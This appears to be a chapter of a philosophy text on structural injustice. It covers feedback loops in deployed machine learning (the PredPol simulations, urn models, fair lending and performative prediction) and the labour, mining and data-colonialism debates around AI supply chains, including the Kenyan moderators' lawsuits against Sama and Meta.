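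In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin argues that being inside an unjust structure gives people power to change it. In her account, structures limit our actions but also partly constitute them, meaning that they help make them the actions they are. Handing over a piece of paper counts as buying a shirt only because property law and currency exist. Similarly, Joan can go on strike only because the hospital employs her, and a strike is powerful because the hospital depends on its nurses. Marin agrees with Hannah Arendt that action can transform the world, but thinks that structures increase this power instead of removing it. She calls it structural power, and says that people are responsible because they have it.

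Marin's argument supports Zheng's, since a role is a good example of a position that gives people power over the structure they belong to. It also answers Joan well if she says she is only one small part of the system. But if every structure that shapes her actions also gives her some power to change it, she has more to do. The demandingness objection therefore still applies to how much she must do. Young and Zheng both give her sensible ways to choose where to start, but neither can tell her when she has done enough.

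Any limit on what Joan owes also affects whether every injustice has a culprit. Estlund notes that changing a structure may take more from people than morality requires. Suppose ending low wages in the garment industry would take five hours a week from everyone connected with it, but each person owes only two. They could all do everything they owe, and the seamstress would still be poor. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Estlund quotes, holds that once everyone has done all that justice requires of them, the world is just. On her view, the seamstress would have no complaint. Someone who finds that hard to accept must either ask more of Joan or admit that there can be injustice without a culprit.

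## Feedback loops in deployed machine learning, from 2016

Young's critics wanted to know how ordinary conduct could add up to an injustice without a culprit. When software makes some of the decisions, researchers can sometimes calculate how this happens. They look for feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the world or the data used to produce its later outputs. Starting in 2016, they worked out several such loops in detail, first in policing and then in lending. Finding the same loops in systems already in use has been much harder.

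### From old records to new ones

Suppose a city's police have patrolled one district more heavily than another for decades. Their records then contain more crimes from that district, even if people in both break the law equally often. A program that predicts crime from those records will rank the district as riskier. The department sends more officers there, they see more offences, and their reports become part of the data for the next prediction. The analyst who uses the official figures may be doing their job well, and so may the officers who go where they are sent and record what they see.

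The loop depends on the gap between crimes committed and crimes recorded, which can be very large. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac 2018) cites a study of American victim surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which only 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 percent of property crimes had been reported to the police. Police strategy also changes the records. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police began to concentrate on minor offences, though marijuana use is very unlikely to have grown by as much. Records can also understate crime where people distrust the police. Researchers estimated that, after Milwaukee police officers beat a man named Frank Jude, the city's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have.

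### Oakland on a computer

Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac wanted to show how software could amplify such biases, as Lum explained in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They chose PredPol, a well-known American product whose algorithm was public. It divides a city into small squares and gives each a baseline crime rate. Every recorded crime raises the estimate for its square, and the increase fades over time, like the risk of aftershocks following an earthquake. The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and its makers called it race-neutral.

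Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm drug-crime records from Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where the city's drug users lived. The estimated users were spread across Oakland, but the recorded crimes clustered in West Oakland and around Fruitvale, where most residents were poor and not white. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records and would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would discover 20 percent more crime in the grid squares they targeted. The algorithm's predictions increasingly placed most of the crime in those squares.

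The simulation had limits. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that it involved no predictions that police had used. Oakland's police had turned the technology down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported. Critics also objected that PredPol was not meant for drug crimes. Isaac replies that only drug crimes allowed a comparison with health data, and that a PredPol lobbyist had told San Francisco's police that the product could predict drug crimes. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that the loop would appear even if the map of drug users were wrong, because extra discoveries in targeted places make any data unrepresentative. That is correct, but the size of the effect depends on the 20 percent figure, which was assumed.

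### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, simplified predictive policing to drawing coloured balls from an urn, which let them prove what happens in the long run. In the model, one police officer covers two districts, North and South. The urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the district it represents. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball for that district.

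Suppose first that the officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime wherever she goes, and the urn starts with one ball for each district. If she makes her first discovery in North, North will have two balls to the other district's one, so she will go there the next day with a probability of two thirds. Each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level determined by chance. Every division of patrols is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district will end up with more than 90 percent of them.

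A longer history makes the outcome more predictable but no fairer. If the urn starts with 60 balls for North and 40 for South, left over from years of heavier policing in North, then North's long-run share will be 60 percent on average and will very probably fall between 50 and 70. The officer never finds out that the districts are alike, because she collects most of her evidence where she already goes. On average, this loop neither worsens nor corrects the old inequality.

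Suppose that the chance of discovering a crime is 10 percent in North and 11 percent in South. Ensign and colleagues thought patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give South 11/21 of them, or 52.4 percent, but South eventually gets them all. If the officer starts by dividing her time equally, 52.4 percent of the new balls will be South's. Once South has 52.4 percent of all the balls, she goes there more often, and 54.8 percent of the next ones are South's. Whatever South's share is, its share of the new balls is larger, so its share keeps growing until North has no patrols left.

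South's share of patrols can grow very slowly, however. If the urn starts with ten balls for each district, average rates imply that South would take roughly 800 years to reach even two thirds of patrols at one patrol a day, or about eight years at a hundred a day. Discarding old records speeds up the shift. In a simulation based on Oakland, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They paired the district with the most recorded crime with the district that had the second most. The first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share moved towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

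Crime reports from residents are a partial remedy, since people can call the police from a district that no officer has visited. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as crimes that officers discover, the urn model's formula gives South 53.6 percent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4 percent. The error grows as the gap between the districts' crime rates widens. A district with twice as much crime as its neighbour should get 67 percent of patrols but gets 73 percent.

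Ensign and colleagues also corrected the discoveries themselves, by keeping a smaller share of the records from places where police go more often. If the officer spends 900 days in South and 100 in North, she discovers about 99 crimes in South and 10 in North, which makes South look about ten times as dangerous. The correction is to keep each South record with a probability of 10 percent, North's share of the patrols, and each North record with a probability of 90 percent, South's share. That leaves about 9.9 records from South and 9 from North, and the ratio is again 11 to 10. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. A police department could filter its data this way without access to the program's code. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on a simulated PredPol, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct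 ratio.

The correction removes only the bias that comes from where police patrol, so it works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search young men in North but leave young men in South alone, North's figures will be too high even after the department adjusts for the number of patrols.

### The Los Angeles trial

From November 2011 to January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police took part in a randomised trial of the method behind PredPol. Every day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers didn't know which.

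Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when an analyst chose the patrol boxes with arrests on days when an algorithm did. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66 percent of the arrests studied on the analyst's days and 67 percent on the algorithm's. Total arrests in each division hardly changed. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those boxes also had at least about twice as many reported crimes, and arrests per crime did not rise.

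This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed than an analyst's judgment did. It is weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the urn model predicts only a mild loop from such data. The algorithm's days and the analyst's days were also mixed at random, so crimes that police recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's later maps, and vice versa. A loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

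Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that arrests may have been biased on both kinds of day. They also think pessimism may be warranted if police feed such a system data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The doubling matters even though the percentages for the whole division did not change, because anyone who lived in one of the algorithm's boxes had more police around. In Southwest, officers arrested 71 Black people inside the analyst's boxes and 158 inside the algorithm's, over the same number of days.

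PredPol's customers left mostly for other reasons. According to Motherboard, the police in Milpitas and Richmond, both near Oakland, dropped the product early, and departments in the area doubted that predicting crime would help prevent it. Los Angeles stopped using it in April 2020, citing cost, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing two months later. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

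Outsiders could rarely study PredPol's software in use because, as The Markup explained, companies like PredPol did not publish their raw data. Its reporters eventually found millions of predictions on an unsecured server, and these fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. This confirms that the predictions were skewed in real use, but it does not show that feedback increased the skew.

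Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover maps of risky places, such as those PredPol made.

### Loans that lower credit scores

A rule meant to help a disadvantaged group can also start a harmful process. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how credit scores change after a bank adopts a common fairness standard. It assumes that repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. As in the mortgage example, the penalty is twice the gain, so the break-even chance of repaying is two thirds.

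Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. It makes money only on people whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. A bank that seeks only profit will therefore turn away everyone whose score a loan would probably damage, but also some people it could have helped, those with a 67 to 80 percent chance of repaying.

Now suppose the law requires the bank to approve the same proportion of Black and white applicants. If most applicants are white, the bank loses less by approving more Black applicants than by rejecting many profitable white ones. It may then lend to Black applicants with only a 60 percent chance of repaying, whose credit scores fall by 15 points on average. The average score of the group the legislators wanted to help then goes down, even though the bank has followed the law.

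Liu and colleagues simulated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average Black score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did not lower the average. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower it in either case. Liu and colleagues also proposed letting the bank aim directly to raise the group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. This requires fairly accurate predictions of how loans will affect people.

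These results depend on the assumption that being refused a loan does no harm. In the main model, someone who doesn't get a loan keeps the same score, even though she may have lost the chance to buy a home or start a business. A credit score is a poor measure of how well her life is going. Liu and colleagues also found that equal-lending rules can help in more cases if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, which supporters of such rules often suspect. Zhang and Hosoi report a contrary result from a similar model, in which Williams and Kolter changed how scores respond to loans. They found that unconstrained lending could increase inequality, while fairness rules sometimes brought the groups together. The choice between these rules therefore depends on facts about borrowers that neither model provides.

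### Predictions that make themselves true

In policing, the loop distorts the records. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, and then the records may be accurate. Suppose a lender charges more interest to people it considers risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. Say that 10 percent of a group would default if the lender predicted no defaults, and that each percentage point in the prediction raises the actual rate by half a point. If the lender predicts 10 percent, 15 percent default. If it then raises its prediction to 15 percent, 17.5 percent default. With further updates, the predicted and actual rates both approach 20 percent. At that point the prediction is correct, and an auditor who checks it against the data will find nothing wrong, even though the lender's predictions caused half of the defaults.

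Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write *θ* for the numbers that define a model, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The loss ℓ(*z*; *θ*) measures the model's error on a case *z*. A model *θ*<sub>PS</sub> is *performatively stable* if

*θ*<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], where *z* comes from *D*(*θ*<sub>PS</sub>).

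No other model would have a lower average error on the data that this model produces. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes this as an equilibrium that requires no retraining. In the lending example, *θ* is the predicted default rate, and its stable value is 20 percent.

Companies often retrain a model on the latest data, deploy the new version and repeat. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a condition that guarantees this process will approach a single stable point: *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *γ* is the least amount by which the loss must curve, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. With squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1. The lender's *ε* is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable point. *Statistical Inference under Performativity*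 (2025) calls this convergence at a linear rate. If each added point of predicted risk caused 1.2 points of actual default, the prediction would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

A stable model may not be the best one available, even by the lender's own standard of accuracy. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error on the data that it would itself produce. If the lender predicted that nobody would default, 10 percent of borrowers would, and the average squared error would be 0.10. At the stable point the error is 0.16, because defaults are harder to predict when one in five people default than when one in ten do. Retraining will never reach the lower error, since each round treats the current borrowers as fixed. The optimal model may also be bad for borrowers, because a model can reduce its error by making people more predictable, including by making them certain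 to default.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, found a loop of this kind in the home value estimates that the American property website Zillow publishes. Sellers and buyers responded to the estimates, and Zillow's algorithm then took the resulting prices into account. But each response was smaller than the change that prompted it, and their simulation suggested that disturbances would therefore fade instead of growing. The lender's loop settles down for the same reason, though the response was measured only in the Zillow study.

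Language models may create a feedback loop when developers train them on text generated by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations produced nonsense. If that happened in a commercial model, people whose language or experience is uncommon in the training data would probably notice first. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models did not collapse when researchers added generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Both were laboratory experiments, and commercial developers filter their data in ways they rarely disclose.

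### One model, many employers

Loops become harder to escape when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects a fifth of qualified applicants. If the programs make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program, and it treats that person's application the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could discover the problem by checking its own results.

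Creel and Hellman (2022) argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rejection by one employer need not wrong anybody, but that arbitrarily excluding someone from a large part of the labour market needs justification. This resembles Young's account of Sandy, who could have coped with one landlord's demand for a large deposit if other landlords had not demanded the same. Feedback can then make the exclusion last. An applicant whom everyone rejects gains no experience, so her next application looks weaker. As Ensign and colleagues note, hiring software gets information only about the people employers hire, so nobody learns that she would have done the job well.

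Buying models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study included a résumé-screening task, but it only simulated the effect on the job market.

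A lawsuit in California may eventually provide evidence from real employers. Derek Mobley says he applied without success for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over forty, but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

### Observed and simulated loops

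The Zillow study is the clearest evidence here of a complete feedback loop in deployment, because the researchers measured how people and the algorithm responded to each other. Their finding that disturbances die out, however, comes from a simulation based on those measurements. Researchers have observed parts of the policing loop: police strategy changed the number of recorded crimes in New York, and PredPol's predictions fell more heavily on some neighbourhoods than others. But the evidence that patrols become increasingly concentrated as a result comes from simulations and proofs. The fall in credit scores under equal lending was also simulated, starting from real scores. Researchers have measured shared errors directly in language models, but have only simulated their effect on job seekers.

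The lack of field evidence is only weak evidence that harmful loops are rare. To detect one, a researcher needs to know where the software sent people, what they found there and what they would have found elsewhere. Companies and police departments have the first two kinds of information but often keep them private. Nobody has the third unless someone deliberately collects it. A police department could do so by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen districts, since in the urn model an officer who chooses her district at random learns the true crime rates. A lender could approve a few applicants its model would reject, and an employer could interview a few. Each would sacrifice a little to get the information, and the people who stand to gain most from it, such as the residents of an over-patrolled district, can't collect it themselves.

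## Data labour, mining and data colonialism, from 2019

The models in those loops learn from data that people produce, sort and check, often for a few dollars an hour. In 2019 Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, an anthropologist and a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, called this "ghost work" because customers mistake the results for the work of software. Writers on AI have since traced the supply chain back through data workers to miners. They have often compared it with the sweatshops in Young's essays, but the comparison fits some parts of the chain much better than others.

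### From the mine to the chatbot

An AI system depends on copper, cobalt and many other minerals, which refineries turn into usable metals. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips go into data centres, which pollute places like Boxtown. Developers collect text, pictures and recordings from the web and from their users. Data workers then label this material, filter out violent or sexual content, and rate a model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Social media moderators, who remove harmful posts, do closely related work, often for the same contractors.

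People in these positions differ greatly in how much they would lose by leaving. A company like Meta, which owns Facebook, can end a contract. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in Nairobi in April 2026, Sama gave notice of layoffs affecting 1,108 people, according to the Associated Press article *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers in Kenya* (2026). A worker may lose much more than a customer. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, notes that when Meta decided in January 2023 to close its Nairobi moderation hub, more than 200 jobs were lost and many of the workers were left without work permits. Users can leave a chatbot in a minute, but they can't withdraw what it has already learned from them.

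Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, argues that the multinational companies at the end of the chain hold power over all of it. She therefore holds them morally responsible for mining, which she classes as an avoidable injustice, and for labour exploitation, which she classes as a deliberate one. She may be right about labour, but the claim is harder to show for mining.

### Cobalt

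Cobalt helps keep some lithium-ion batteries stable. The US Geological Survey estimated that the Democratic Republic of Congo produced about 220,000 of the roughly 290,000 tonnes mined worldwide in 2024, or 76 percent. Industrial mines produce most of the Congolese cobalt, but people, including children, dig some of it with hand tools. In 2018 Célestin Banza Lubaba Nkulu and colleagues reported that residents of a Kolwezi neighbourhood where people dug for cobalt had much more of it in their blood and urine than residents of a nearby area. Children there also showed signs of DNA damage. The Congolese government halted cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise the price, and now limits them to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027.

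AI probably accounts for very little of the demand for cobalt. Batteries take roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, mostly for electric cars, phones and laptops. There seems to be no reliable separate figure for AI, but a rough estimate is possible. Chips contain only traces of cobalt, so the main use in a data centre is backup batteries. A very large data centre, drawing one gigawatt, would need about 83,000 kilowatt-hours of storage to run for five minutes in a power cut. One common battery type typically contains 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, so that much storage would contain about 17 tonnes, as much as 1,400 electric cars. A hundred such data centres would need less than 1 percent of one year's cobalt output, and many operators use cobalt-free batteries.

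An AI developer that gave up cobalt would therefore hardly change conditions in Kolwezi. Makers of cars and phones have more power over those conditions, but they are also hard to sue. In 2019 former child miners and the families of children killed in the mines sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla in the United States. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in March 2024, holding that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through the global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with those who used forced labour. This is close to what Browne means by untraceability. On Young's account, the companies would share responsibility for changing the trade even if they were not legally liable.

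### Is taking data colonial?

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue more broadly that companies now take data from daily life much as colonial powers once took land, metals and labour. People increasingly socialise, shop, exercise and do office work through platforms that record what they do. Companies treat these records as a raw material, free to anyone able to process it, which Couldry and Mejias liken to the old claim that colonised land belonged to nobody. They also compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento* of 1513, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. Colonial plunder helped make industrial capitalism possible, and they think the taking of data is preparing another stage of capitalism, in which almost anything people do can be a source of profit.

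One objection to the comparison with colonialism is that data can be copied. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call data "nonrival", meaning that any number of companies can use the same data at once without using it up. Someone whose messages helped to train a chatbot still has the messages, whereas a farmer who loses her field can no longer plant it. Platforms also don't seize territory, drive out the inhabitants or kill those who resist. People who lost land and relatives to colonial rule may reasonably resent the comparison. In 2012, in another context, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land, and that using the word for other good causes lets settlers feel better without returning anything.

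Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what colonialism did, not how violently it did it. In both historical and data colonialism, a few powers acquire resources on a huge scale and reorganise other people's lives to get them. Under data colonialism, people lose a part of life that no one monitors or steers, rather than the data itself. They also hold that data colonialism builds on the inequalities that historical colonialism left behind, and so does not replace it.

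This deals with the point about copying but makes the idea very broad. English landowners who enclosed common land also took resources and reorganised lives, and we don't usually call that colonialism. The analogy works best where the people who lose control of their data had already lost other things to a colonial power. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software and declined to give them to outside companies. Four years later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data included 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku still had its recordings, but a foreign company could now offer Māori speech technology without asking Māori people, whose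 grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking the language.

Young's definition of structural injustice requires that a group be under threat of domination or deprivation. Supplying data does not by itself put a group under that threat, because almost everyone online does it. A London shopper and a Māori speaker both supply recordings of their lives, but only the Māori speaker's language is at stake.

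An argument for sharing the benefits of AI may not need the colonial analogy. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) hold that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. One of their five arguments is that inventors draw on knowledge that humanity built together. On this view, Māori speakers have a claim on Whisper's benefits even if OpenAI took nothing from them. However, everyone else has the same claim, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish it from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which is what Te Hiku wanted. The argument also leaves out what companies owe to data workers in particular, who did contribute and were paid.

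### Pay and health

In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. From late 2021, about three dozen Sama employees read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter to recognise such text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70 and said that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs and staff. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and psychological care. Perrigo had contracts and payslips, so his report is unusually good evidence about pay and contract rates, but it concerns one small project that ended in early 2022.

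Ratings cover more companies in less detail. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Its 2023 ratings of 15 online work platforms drew partly on a survey of 752 workers in 94 countries. It gave Sama five points in a separate assessment that year. Fairwork awards a point only if it finds evidence that a company meets the standard, so a low score may reflect bad conditions or a lack of evidence.

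Researchers can ask workers about things that companies don't record. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for a 2025 report, and recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, 15 data workers investigated their own workplaces. One of them, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, had moderated posts about the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, and described colleagues who turned to drugs to cope. Workers will tell a former colleague things they would hide from a stranger, although people with bad experiences may be more willing to take part in such research.

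Moderators have also described post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and insomnia to journalists. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) begins with a former university science teacher who started seeing his friends' faces within weeks of joining Sama. In 2024 Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 144 of the moderators who were suing Meta. He diagnosed PTSD in all of them, and found it severe or extremely severe in 81 percent. He examined them for the lawsuit and had no comparison group, so the figures don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, but they suggest that many of the people he examined are seriously ill.

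The companies dispute the charge of neglect. Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited psychological support, while Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard and provide trained practitioners on site. Kenya's minimum wage varies by job and place, so Sama's claim is hard to assess without knowing which minimum it used. *Time* gave $1.52 an hour as the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes court papers in which the moderators say they were paid about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for people doing the same job abroad. Some said their medical cover was 50,000 shillings, or roughly $390.

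### In the courts

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges irregular pay, poor psychological support and dismissal for trying to form a union. A larger group (183 to 187 people, depending on the report) sued in March 2023. They say that Sama dismissed them unfairly and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

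Meta replied that it did no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In 2023 a labour court judge held that Meta was their "true employer", and Nothias explains that this was partly because they worked with Facebook's own software. Meta then agreed to mediation, which failed. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed but overturned an order to keep paying the dismissed moderators.

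No court has yet decided whether the moderators' claims are true. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that rulings due in February 2026 were late. Two months later the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The order settled only a point of procedure, though allAfrica called it a ruling in the moderators' favour. The larger case was before the court again on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) stresses that the allegations are not established findings.

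Newer claims concern AI training directly. In a suit that Muthoni reported in August 2026, 30 people say Sama had them label video for Meta's AI, including footage from Meta's smart glasses. One says the material on his first day was entirely sexual, and that when he protested he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An exit form filed with the court forbids former employees from discussing the company for five years. The workers want the court to cancel the agreement and award each of them 100 million shillings, about $770,000.

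Outsourcing has also exposed Meta to a case in the Kenyan High Court brought by petitioners who never worked for it. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. Gunmen killed the father of one of the Ethiopians during the war, after posts had attacked him. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the court accepted the case because Facebook posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the petition was filed. The petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages. If they are right, poor moderation harms the people targeted in posts as well as the moderators who have to review them.

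Moderators in richer countries have made similar complaints. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators, most of whom worked for contractors. In Spain, a union wants a court to cancel 2,062 layoffs at Telus, which moderated posts for Meta in Barcelona. The union says more than half of those workers had already taken legal action over pay. According to AFP's *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, Meta's lawyer called its relationship with Telus "purely commercial". Both companies said the layoffs were for economic reasons.

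### Who sets the conditions?

Responsibility on the largest online piecework platforms is as diffuse as it is in the department store's supply chain in Young's example. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, thousands of customers post small tasks, and no single customer sets the going rate. A researcher who pays fairly for a hundred labels barely changes what a worker earns in a month.

The Nairobi hub was different because it served one buyer. Meta supplied the software, and its decision to close the hub ended the jobs. OpenAI agreed an hourly price with Sama in writing, so we can calculate what better pay would have cost. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours. Raising pay from $2 to $4 an hour would have added $32,000, or 16 percent, to OpenAI's bill if Sama had passed on the whole increase. We can't infer from this that OpenAI knew what the workers earned, but it could have asked, and it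 could have put a minimum wage in the contract. If failing to do so was wrong at all, it was ordinary negligence, which the liability model can deal with.

Testing for a structural explanation by replacing the participants gives a more mixed result. Meta replaced Sama with Majorel, and moderation later moved to Accra in Ghana. In 2025 the *Guardian* reported that moderators there also complained of trauma and low pay, which Majorel's owner, Teleperformance, disputed. Since similar complaints followed a change of contractor and country, Sama's managers can't be the whole explanation. Meta was the buyer throughout, but OpenAI's project led to much the same complaints. This suggests a cause wider than Meta, such as the shortage of other jobs for educated young Kenyans. However, one contractor with two customers is too small a sample to show whether the cause is structural.

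Legislators can also decide how far responsibility extends. In December 2024, after Sama approached President William Ruto about its legal troubles, he told the company that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". His government's bill was still before parliament. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that business groups wanted responsibility to stay mainly with the outsourcing company, while workers wanted it to extend to companies that control or benefit from their work. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it was awaiting Ruto's signature in late September.

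The majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, presented the bill as a gain for workers because it would recognise remote and outsourced staff as employees, allAfrica reported. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the bill makes firms like Sama answer for workers' claims and in effect frees firms like Meta from them. Both could be right, since workers would gain a legal employer but lose recourse against the company with the most money and control. Kipruto, in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, reports that a court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature. If the bill becomes law, courts may find it harder to hold Meta liable even where it set the workers' conditions. The people who created this gap in responsibility would be identifiable, as Mantouvalou found with the benefit rules that trapped Toni.

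### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of sweatshops argue that such jobs are usually the best ones available. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski holds that a worker who accepts a bad job shows that she prefers it to her other options, so removing that option is likely to hurt her. It also seems odd to blame a company that gives poor people some benefit more than one that gives them none. Data work is often better than the local alternatives. A randomised study of Sama's programme in Nairobi, led by economists at MIT, found that applicants offered both training and a job referral did better in employment and earnings than those offered neither.

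This may not hold in every industry. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon randomly offered factory jobs to some of nearly 1,000 applicants in Ethiopia. The jobs paid no better overall than the informal work available to the others, and they increased serious health problems. Most people who took them soon left. Data workers may also know too little about a job for their acceptance to mean much. One of the moderators suing Meta says that nobody at his interview warned him about what he would see, and that on his first day he watched militants kill five men. He stayed because he did not want to lose his new job.

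Even an informed worker who gains from a job can be exploited. In an English case of 1903, a tugboat's master found a ship in danger and offered its captain a choice of "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed and was clearly better off than without the rope, but the court cut the payment to £200. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation can be wrong even when both sides benefit and consent, because one takes unfair advantage of the other. He judged unfairness by comparison with the price in a competitive market. This standard is less helpful in Nairobi, where many people compete for few jobs and the market wage may itself be very low. Jeremy Snyder suggests another standard, that employers who can afford it owe a decent minimum to people who depend on them for a living.

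The comparison with other local jobs also takes their poor quality as given, but Young considered it part of the injustice. A company can therefore offer better jobs and still profit from the conditions that make the other jobs bad. Raising pay could nevertheless lead to job losses. Meta's departures from Nairobi and Barcelona show how quickly a buyer can leave, although no court has found that it left because workers complained. The risk of job losses was probably small in OpenAI's case, where doubling the highest wage would have cost $32,000.

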